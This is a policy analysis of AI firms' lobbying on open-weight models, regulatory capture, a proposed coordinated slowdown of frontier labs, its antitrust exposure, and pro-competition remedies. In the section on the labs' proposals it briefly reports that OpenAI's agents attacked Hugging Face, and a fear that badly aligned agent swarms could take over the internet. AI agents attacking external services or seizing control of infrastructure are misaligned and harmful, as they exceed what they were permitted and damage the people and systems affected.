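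Companies continued to shape the rules after the Act passed. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* summarises a 2026 study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who argue that the EU has given large technology companies a growing role in carrying out the rules that apply to them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta refused. The large closed developers may have found the code easy to accept because much of it resembled what they already did.

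### The 2024 comments on open weights

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. The consultation gave closed labs that wanted the government to restrict open release an obvious chance to argue for it.

OpenAI did not ask for that. It wrote that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open weights and models that customers reach through a developer's servers. But it promoted the advantages of its own approach, citing state-linked hackers whose accounts it had closed with Microsoft's help.

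In a policy essay that March, Anthropic accepted that most models being openly released at the time were safe to release. But it thought that full openness for frontier models might prove hard to reconcile with public safety, and that testing should decide the question. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed restrictions in their comments to the NTIA, with Meta stressing marginal risk.

The NTIA reported in July 2024 that it had too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The outcome favoured open developers, and the closed labs had not tried very hard to prevent it.

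### Letters on California's Senate Bill 1047

SB 1047 was a harder test because it could have become binding law, and its duty of care over modified copies of models would have burdened developers that publish weights the most.

In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, Meta objected that the bill would discourage open release. Google sent objections too. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 100 young companies. TechNet, a trade association whose members included Microsoft, also opposed the bill.

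OpenAI joined the bill's opponents on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He argued that Congress should regulate the national security risks of frontier models, though Congress was not close to passing such a law.

Anthropic took longer to decide. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators removed the state's power to act before any harm had happened and relied more on liability afterwards. Legislators made some of the changes it wanted. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain.

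A company that mainly wanted to hold back open-weight rivals had good reason to support SB 1047, but OpenAI opposed it. The bill would also have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, and the company may have expected them to cost more than it would gain from weaker competition. If so, its opposition is weak evidence of how it would respond to a less expensive rule. Anthropic supported a rule that would have bound it, after helping to make the rule milder, so its conduct can support either view of its motives.

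### Washington in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. In its March submission, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the labs and the federal government instead of the licensing it had proposed earlier. The partnership would shield participants from state AI laws. OpenAI also described DeepSeek as state-controlled and proposed that allied countries ban Chinese-made models that posed security risks.

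OpenAI's proposed ban came closest to a large firm asking the government to act against open-weight competitors. OpenAI did not make clear whether the ban would cover weights that a company downloads and runs on its own machines. After press reports about the proposal, a spokesperson said that OpenAI did not want to restrict people from using models like DeepSeek's. The spokesperson said it wanted to give more countries access to American chips if they kept risky Chinese technology out of their data centres.

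Anthropic asked for government testing of models for national security risks and for tighter chip controls. The company mentioned that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of the company's test questions about biological weapons, but it did not ask for a ban on open weights. Google wanted federal law to override state laws and complained that the AI Diffusion Rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz defended open models, and the White House's July plan encouraged developers to release them.

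That spring Congress also considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for it. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Microsoft had asked for a licensing agency two years earlier, but lobbyists for the company were trying to block state rules when no federal ones existed.

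Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) describes a similar change at OpenAI, from Altman's earlier support for broad regulation to the company's later efforts to avoid it.

### The open letter of July 2026

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and amid reports that American officials might restrict Chinese models, the firms had to take sides on open weights. A group of start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose restrictions. Two days later, Nvidia and Microsoft led a much more powerful coalition.

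The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Google, Amazon or OpenAI. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft, which Willison says shepherded the letter, stopped adding names after more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The final list includes Amazon and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

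The signatories made much the same argument about competition as the critics of containment. They wrote that open weights keep the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands" by creating competition among cloud companies and chipmakers as well as model developers. They warned that relying on a few closed models "weakens competition, and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers".

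They also admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the original developer cannot control weights once they are published, and modified copies are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. They wanted safeguards against "real and demonstrated harms" and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

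A closed lab gave up little by signing. The letter does not oppose safety tests, and a signatory could later support a restriction by deciding that it was no longer premature. The letter defends distillation as a common technique but accepts that governments may act against unlawful copying from closed models. It also recommends keeping frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and using cheaper ones elsewhere, which leaves closed labs their most profitable work.

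Another reason OpenAI's signature is weak evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers that summer about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI could hold that position and still sign the letter. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the signatories were sincere.

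Nvidia and Microsoft had commercial reasons to lead the campaign, and Shepard (2026) points out Nvidia's in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The letter praises customers' freedom to run models on their own infrastructure, which Microsoft's 2023 blueprint would have denied them for the most capable models. Microsoft could reconcile the two positions by supporting openness for models below some level of danger, but the letter does not specify that level.

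Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter on open weights drew accusations that it was protecting its closed models from competition, which Amodei rejected, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. But in its reply, Anthropic disputed that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The refusal probably reflects a real disagreement about safety, since Anthropic could have avoided the bad publicity by signing a vague letter, but the disagreement also suits its business.

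### Rival bills in Illinois and Massachusetts

The two leading labs differ more clearly over state bills. In April 2026 they backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI disasters (Munis, 2026). OpenAI's preferred bill would have limited what developers had to pay. In May, Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits by outsiders.

In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without the tests or the penalties. The state Senate took up the AI provisions as part of a larger economic development bill. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment proposed on 23 July, would have added a definition covering employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents.

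By September, the Massachusetts proposal called for tests every four months. Anthropic and safety groups supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators in August to say the state should copy Illinois instead. A committee of both chambers still had to decide whether to keep the provisions.

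Anthropic's support for the bill counts in its favour, because the tests would have applied to its own models three times a year. The fixed cost of testing might still have given it an advantage over smaller companies that the bill covered. But OpenAI and Google could afford the tests as easily as Anthropic, so the bill would have given it little advantage over its two main competitors.

The tests would not have excluded open-weight developers, although repeated testing is less useful once a developer can no longer withdraw a model.

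### Two studies of regulatory capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied the industry's influence more systematically in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They conducted 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks.

Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory moats because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Both reasons are weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues to protect and DeepSeek has come close to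 the frontier at far lower cost.

A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to meet the same standard, which is closer to the critics' charge. Interviewees also said that companies had tried to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute thresholds. Wei and colleagues note that some who accuse others of capture have interests of their own, citing Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun among their examples.

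The study is limited because the researchers found interviewees partly through people they knew and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews record what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, before the most important state bills and the rise of Chinese open models. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

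In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to the hiring of former officials, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection compiled by experts and chose the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025.

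Two researchers read each article independently. They initially identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. After resolving their disagreements, they agreed on 249 instances. The companies' most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

The choice of articles affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. The list is also broad enough to include breaking copyright law and exaggerating what AI can do. Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, so 249 is a count of reported conduct, not of how often companies got what they wanted.

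Neither study measures lobbying against open models. Wei and colleagues mention open source mainly as something companies invoke to avoid regulation, and their 27 mechanisms include no category for restricting open release. One mechanism, organising small companies to oppose a policy, could describe Microsoft's letter as easily as a campaign for licensing. Both studies suggest that companies mostly try to weaken rules, but detecting attempts to exclude open developers would require a different study, perhaps one that compares the wording companies proposed for particular bills with its effect on developers that publish weights.

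### How the positions compare with commercial interests

The table lists the main positions by firm and type of rule, with the year of each. A dash means the firm did not play a prominent part.

| Firm | Licensing and safety duties | Compute controls | Limits on open weights | Does it match the firm's commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Proposed licences (2023) | Wanted to drop country ceilings but keep security standards (2025) | Organised the letter against restrictions (2026) | Mostly |
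| Google | Objected to SB 1047 (2024); opposed the Massachusetts tests (2026) | Objected to the Diffusion Rule's burden on cloud companies (2025) | Signed the letter (2026) | Yes, except for the letter |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 (2024); refused the EU code (2025) | – | Opposed them (2024, 2026) | Yes |
| Nvidia | – | Opposed the Diffusion Rule (2025) | Led the letter with Microsoft (2026) | Yes |
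| OpenAI | Asked for licences (2023); opposed SB 1047 (2024) and the Massachusetts tests (2026) | Wanted more countries to get chips if they avoided risky Chinese technology (2025) | Favoured both open and closed models (2024); proposed curbs on Chinese models (2025); signed the letter (2026) | Only partly |
| Anthropic | Gave SB 1047 qualified support (2024); backed the Massachusetts tests (2026) | Wanted a stricter Diffusion Rule (2025) | Opposed a ban but wanted mandatory testing (2026) | Mostly, but milder than expected on open weights |
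| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) | – | Opposed them (2024, 2026) | Yes, as an investor in start-ups |

Commercial interest explains most of the table. The companies that sell chips, rent out servers or publish weights defended open models, and Anthropic, which publishes none of its main models, was the most cautious about them. This does not prove that any company was insincere. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic worried about dangerous AI before they started the company, and people who believe in open technology are more likely to work for companies that publish it.

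OpenAI fits the entrenchment argument least well. It has opposed most binding rules since 2024, although a lab that earns its money from closed models should have welcomed licensing and limits on open release. Its request for licences in 2023 may have been sincere, or it may have been an easy way to look responsible while Congress was unlikely to act. Its conduct since then suggests that it values its freedom more than the protection strict rules would give it.

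Google also went against the prediction by signing the letter, but it signed after the first signatories had attracted wide attention. Refusing would have put Google, along with Anthropic, in a public dispute with many of Google's cloud customers. Neither Google nor OpenAI has had to choose between a specific limit on other companies' open models and no limit at all, and a vote on a bill containing such a limit would reveal more than the letter does.

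### Opposition to binding rules

Large firms can cite their lobbying record when critics accuse them of wanting regulation to shut out rivals. Google and Meta have opposed almost every strong state bill, OpenAI has done so since 2024, and Leading the Future spent heavily against a legislator who wrote one. If companies wanted a licensing agency to protect them, they would presumably have spent some of that money pushing for one.

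The private record, as far as outsiders can see it, supports the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If they secretly wanted rules as a barrier to competitors, we would expect them to be more supportive in private than in public.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that large technology companies as a group are seeking strict licensing, though it is weaker for Anthropic, which has supported stricter rules than its competitors. It also doesn't address the details of the rules. A company may oppose a bill and still shape it so that it is easy to comply with if it passes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law. Such laws require little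 of incumbents or anyone else, so they do little to protect incumbents from open-weight rivals.

Weak rules can also help the incumbents, because without binding safety duties the leading labs can release new models faster and keep their lead. But open-weight developers have the same freedom, and in 2026 they used it to narrow the gap. The lobbying against regulation may be bad for public safety, but it has probably helped open developers more than it has hurt them.

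### Supporters with no stake in a lab

Many people who want limits on AI would not profit from them. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported SB 1047, as did the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Issue One also cites a figure that roughly 80% of Americans want rules for AI safety and data security, even if those rules slow development. That figure measures support for regulation in general, not views on open weights.

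Some supporters have closer ties to the industry. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047. Critics noted that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and might have gained business from the bill. Hendrycks gave up the Gray Swan shares and kept supporting the bill. Anthropic's gift to the nonprofit linked to Public First raises a similar concern, because a group that depends on a lab's money may be slow to oppose rules that favour the lab.

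Like Yandle's Baptists, Bengio and Hinton could sincerely support a rule that harms competition. But their sincerity rebuts the claim that companies invented the fear of dangerous AI to get rid of open-source rivals, since people with nothing to sell share that fear.

Opponents of limits also include people with no financial stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify them more freely than closed ones. Legislators can therefore hear arguments for and against restricting open models from people who do not profit either way.

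## Competition law, joint slowdowns and public computing

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI labs agreed in public that their industry should slow down. If they slow down together, dangerous AI abilities may arrive later, but customers also wait longer for better products, and the labs with the best models face less pressure from one another. Competition law normally forbids rivals from making this kind of agreement.

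### What the labs proposed

Anthropic raised the idea of a joint slowdown in June, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic had in mind several well-funded labs in several countries, and wrote that a lab that stopped alone would only change who was in front. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several labs signed a statement in July that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

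On 12 September, Dario Amodei turned the idea into a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for urgency. AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as those, could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
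2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also responded favourably. On 14 September, Altman added that OpenAI would go ahead without a new law or a waiver from the competition authorities. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

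Microsoft's leaders mostly favoured outside checks. Suleyman told Herrera that it was time for the top labs to coordinate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed evaluators (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid 'Slowdown' Debate*). A week later Suleyman said that people should not automatically see regulation as bad (Gao, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*). In November he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, though Abhijith M B (2026, *Really, really nervous*) pointed out that Microsoft was still racing to build frontier AI itself.

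Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, writing in a post that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safety (quoted in ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He wrote that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it secure, and "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". He also wanted labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of self-improving AI.

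The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

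By November both leading labs had more specific proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

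### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause would take that form, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

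The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to stop carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. The notification, verification and penalties that make a pause credible also create written proof of the agreement that a plaintiff could use.

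Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more lenient toward an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, but a lab's lawyers could not count on that.

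Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed the first lawsuit six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California on behalf of other paying customers, and asked for triple damages. Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's remark that certain talks would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. The hardest thing for them to prove may be that there was an agreement at all. In his reply, Altman endorsed a goal and promised to admit evaluators, but he did not set a speed.

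The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts have long protected such requests, even when the resulting law would restrict competition. Labs that could break the law by privately agreeing to limit their pace of development could therefore lawfully lobby for a statute that imposes the same limit on everyone.

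### What an exemption or advance review would do

Guidance from the competition authorities would be the mildest remedy. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and later opened an inquiry into possible new ones (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026). New guidelines could explain which safety arrangements the agencies would judge under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to sue over a particular plan. Neither guidelines nor a letter would prevent a lawsuit by a state or a private lawsuit like the one in California.

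An exemption passed by Congress could stop both. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That model fits an exchange of test results or warnings much better than an agreement to delay products, which goes well beyond sharing information.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a closer precedent. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose, and the agreement expires after five years. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It is unclear whether a slowdown in AI would fit the Act's purposes, but a similar review would let officials remove terms that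 safety does not require, such as an agreement on prices or a ban on supplying outsiders.

Congress could avoid the problem by ordering developers to stop at a specified capability, because obeying the order would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The charge of self-interest

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In his September essay, Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, whereas a broad exemption could also protect talks that have little to do with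 safety.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei should not set the pace, even if his concern was genuine, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's wording gives this objection some support. He promised developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which appeals only to companies that already have an advantage.

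The timing counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a request for guidance on permissible safety coordination that Anthropic first made in June 2023. Anthropic was then well behind OpenAI, and a freeze would have kept it there.

Labs have already cooperated in ways that serve both safety and profit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. This protects their products from cheaper competitors, many of them open-weight. The same month as the report, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, told Semafor that his staff discussed AI companies' information-sharing "every single day", but would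 not comment on this case. Anthropic has also given selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find security flaws, through Project Glasswing. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that without oversight this consortium could become a front for an illegal cartel.

### If only the leaders slow down

Suppose the leading labs are 12 months from a dangerous capability and outsiders are 18 months from it. If the leaders agree to work at half speed, they will need 24 months. The outsiders will catch up after 12 months and reach the capability after 18, so the pact will delay it by six months instead of twelve. A pact that leaves outsiders' speed unchanged can delay the capability by no more than the leaders' head start.

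The result changes if outsiders depend on the leaders. They may train on the leaders' outputs, copy their published methods or learn from their products what is possible. If the leaders' slowdown therefore cuts outsiders to three-quarters of their previous speed, outsiders also need 24 months. The leaders stay ahead until the end, and the world gains the full year. The pact works better for both safety and the incumbents when outsiders copy more.

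A pact could still benefit the leading labs financially even if they lost customers, because it would save them money. If, again for illustration, each lab spends $20 billion a year developing its next models, working at half speed could save it $10 billion a year. The lab would gain overall unless outsiders reduced its annual profits by more than that. Amodei wants labs to use the extra time on safety, and a lab that did so would save less. Embedded evaluators could check how the lab used its staff and chips.

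Meta has shown that a rich outsider can move quickly. In October it released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, that Zuckerberg said had reached the frontier, and he again rejected a joint slowdown. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) cites two independent testing firms that praised the models, one of which ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. But Meta planned to spend $145 billion on computing and other capital projects in 2026, so its progress is weak evidence of whether a small open-weight lab could take the same opportunity.

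### If the slowdown becomes law for everyone

A statutory slowdown could freeze the ranking of developers, but only if it limits how fast each one improves. Suppose the leader has a capability score of 100 and a follower has 80. If the law lets each improve by 10 points a year, they will have 130 and 110 after three years, and the follower can never catch up, however good its ideas are. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 110, the leader reaches it after one year and has to wait, while the follower, still improving by 10 points a year, catches up after three.

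OpenAI's November proposal resembles the ceiling, so it would let weaker closed labs catch up, at least until the leader passed the next test. Open-weight developers might be unable to pass the first test, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. The gap between closed labs could shrink while the gap between closed and open models became permanent. Amodei's speed limits would let followers catch up if they applied only at the frontier, but not if they limited every developer's rate of progress.

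The table lists the facts that decide which outcome is more likely.

| Fact to establish | Outsiders tend to catch up if | The ranking tends to freeze if |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to slow down | Only the leading labs | Every developer |
| What the rule limits | The highest permitted capability | Each developer's rate of improvement |
| How outsiders make progress | Mostly through their own research | Mostly by copying the leaders |
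| Access to chips | Outsiders can buy or rent more | The leaders hold most of the supply |
| What leaders may do meanwhile | They stop internal development too | They delay releases but keep improving models privately |
| How the slowdown ends | On a fixed date or after a test open to all | When the leaders agree |

Much of this was still undecided at the end of November, but a voluntary pact would clearly have left out important developers. Meta had refused, and the public exchanges in September included no Chinese lab. Such a pact might still deprive subscribers of faster improvements, as the plaintiffs allege, but it would be a poor way to shut out open-weight rivals. An American statute would bind Meta but not Chinese developers, who would be restricted only by the chip controls. As with licensing, American open-weight developers would be at the greatest disadvantage.

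Antitrust law is therefore toughest on a private agreement to slow down, the version that would probably entrench the labs least. A judge can strike down such an agreement, but only the legislature can prevent a badly designed statute from locking in the labs' current ranking. Safety warnings deserve attention, but they should not be used as an excuse to entrench American labs. Several measures could reduce that danger, whether or not the labs slow down.

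### Public computing

A government can buy computing power and lend it to universities and small developers, so that the ability to train a model depends less on money. It can also require safety tests as a condition of use, without restricting anyone who trains a model elsewhere.

Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. At the speed assumed earlier for such chips, it could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost 18 months, even if nobody else used the machine. OpenAI was using about 300 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Public computing on this scale can support research and useful small models but cannot create a frontier competitor.

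American plans are not much larger. In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. Even if all of that went on renting chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay for about 25,000 running continuously over the six years. The pilot that began in 2024 relies partly on gifts from the industry, including $30 million in technology from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. A programme meant to reduce dependence on large companies can therefore introduce researchers to their products. California's 2025 AI safety law also set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but the legislature still has to find money to build it.

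### Subsidised testing

Free or subsidised testing removes part of the fixed cost that makes safety rules hardest on small firms. It also produces results that do not come from the developer or a competitor. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models, including Kimi K3, at public expense.

Drug regulation has a long-standing subsidy of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration charges about $4.7 million to review a new medicine that needs clinical data, but waives the fee for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees. The company must still pay for the clinical trials, which usually cost far more. Similarly, an AI developer offered a free test would still have to pay its staff while it waited for the result, and fix the model if it failed.

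A levy on the largest developers could fund the tests. If a thorough evaluation cost $2 million and 50 small developers each needed one a year, the total would be $100 million a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. The tests would remain independent only if the companies that paid the levy had no say in how the laboratory spent it. The laboratory would also need enough staff to avoid a queue.

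### Expiry dates

If a rule lapses unless legislators renew it, its supporters have to show periodically that it still works. That is useful in a field where a threshold can be out of date within a year or two. An expiry date would suit an antitrust exemption especially well, since the argument for a slowdown is that developers need extra time for a particular task.

The exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks shows how expiry dates can cause problems. Congress passed it in 2015 in a law set to expire after ten years. In autumn 2025 the law lapsed for about six weeks during a budget dispute that had little to do with its merits, before Congress revived it with a short extension. During the lapse, companies could not be sure they still had legal protection. Regular renewal also favours firms with permanent lobbyists, who get another chance to change the rule each time. An automatic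 review by an independent body before the expiry date would give legislators a basis for their decision other than lobbying.

### Fair treatment by cloud and model suppliers

A ban on discrimination would require a dominant supplier to offer competitors the same terms it offers similar customers. The ban would matter more if governments asked cloud companies to check who trains large models, because a company could then turn away a rival and cite safety as the reason.

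Model suppliers can also cut off competitors. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had built its product partly on Claude and had only a few days to find other capacity. With an open-weight model, it could have moved to another host.

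Europe has gone furthest with such rules. The EU's Data Act obliges cloud companies to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should also come under the Digital Markets Act. That act limits how the largest platforms may treat business users and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that the two companies each had 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure.

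Equal treatment is hard to enforce when some refusals are justified. A supplier should be able to reject a customer who wants help with a cyberattack, and outsiders often cannot tell a real concern from a pretext. A rule could require suppliers to give written reasons for refusals that an independent body can check within days. Even then, a cloud company that is short of chips could put a competitor at the back of the queue without refusing it.

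### Merger control

Competition authorities can stop a large company from buying a rival before it becomes a threat. Suleyman's move to Microsoft tested this power. In March 2024, Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff and reportedly paid the start-up about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Although Microsoft did not buy the company, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated the deal as a merger. It cleared the deal that September because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

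The decision showed that an authority can review a deal regardless of its legal form, though by then the staff had been at Microsoft for almost six months. Merger control also cannot reduce a lead that a company has built itself. Merger control would matter more during a slowdown, because a lab barred from improving its own model could still use the money it saved to buy an outsider that was catching up.
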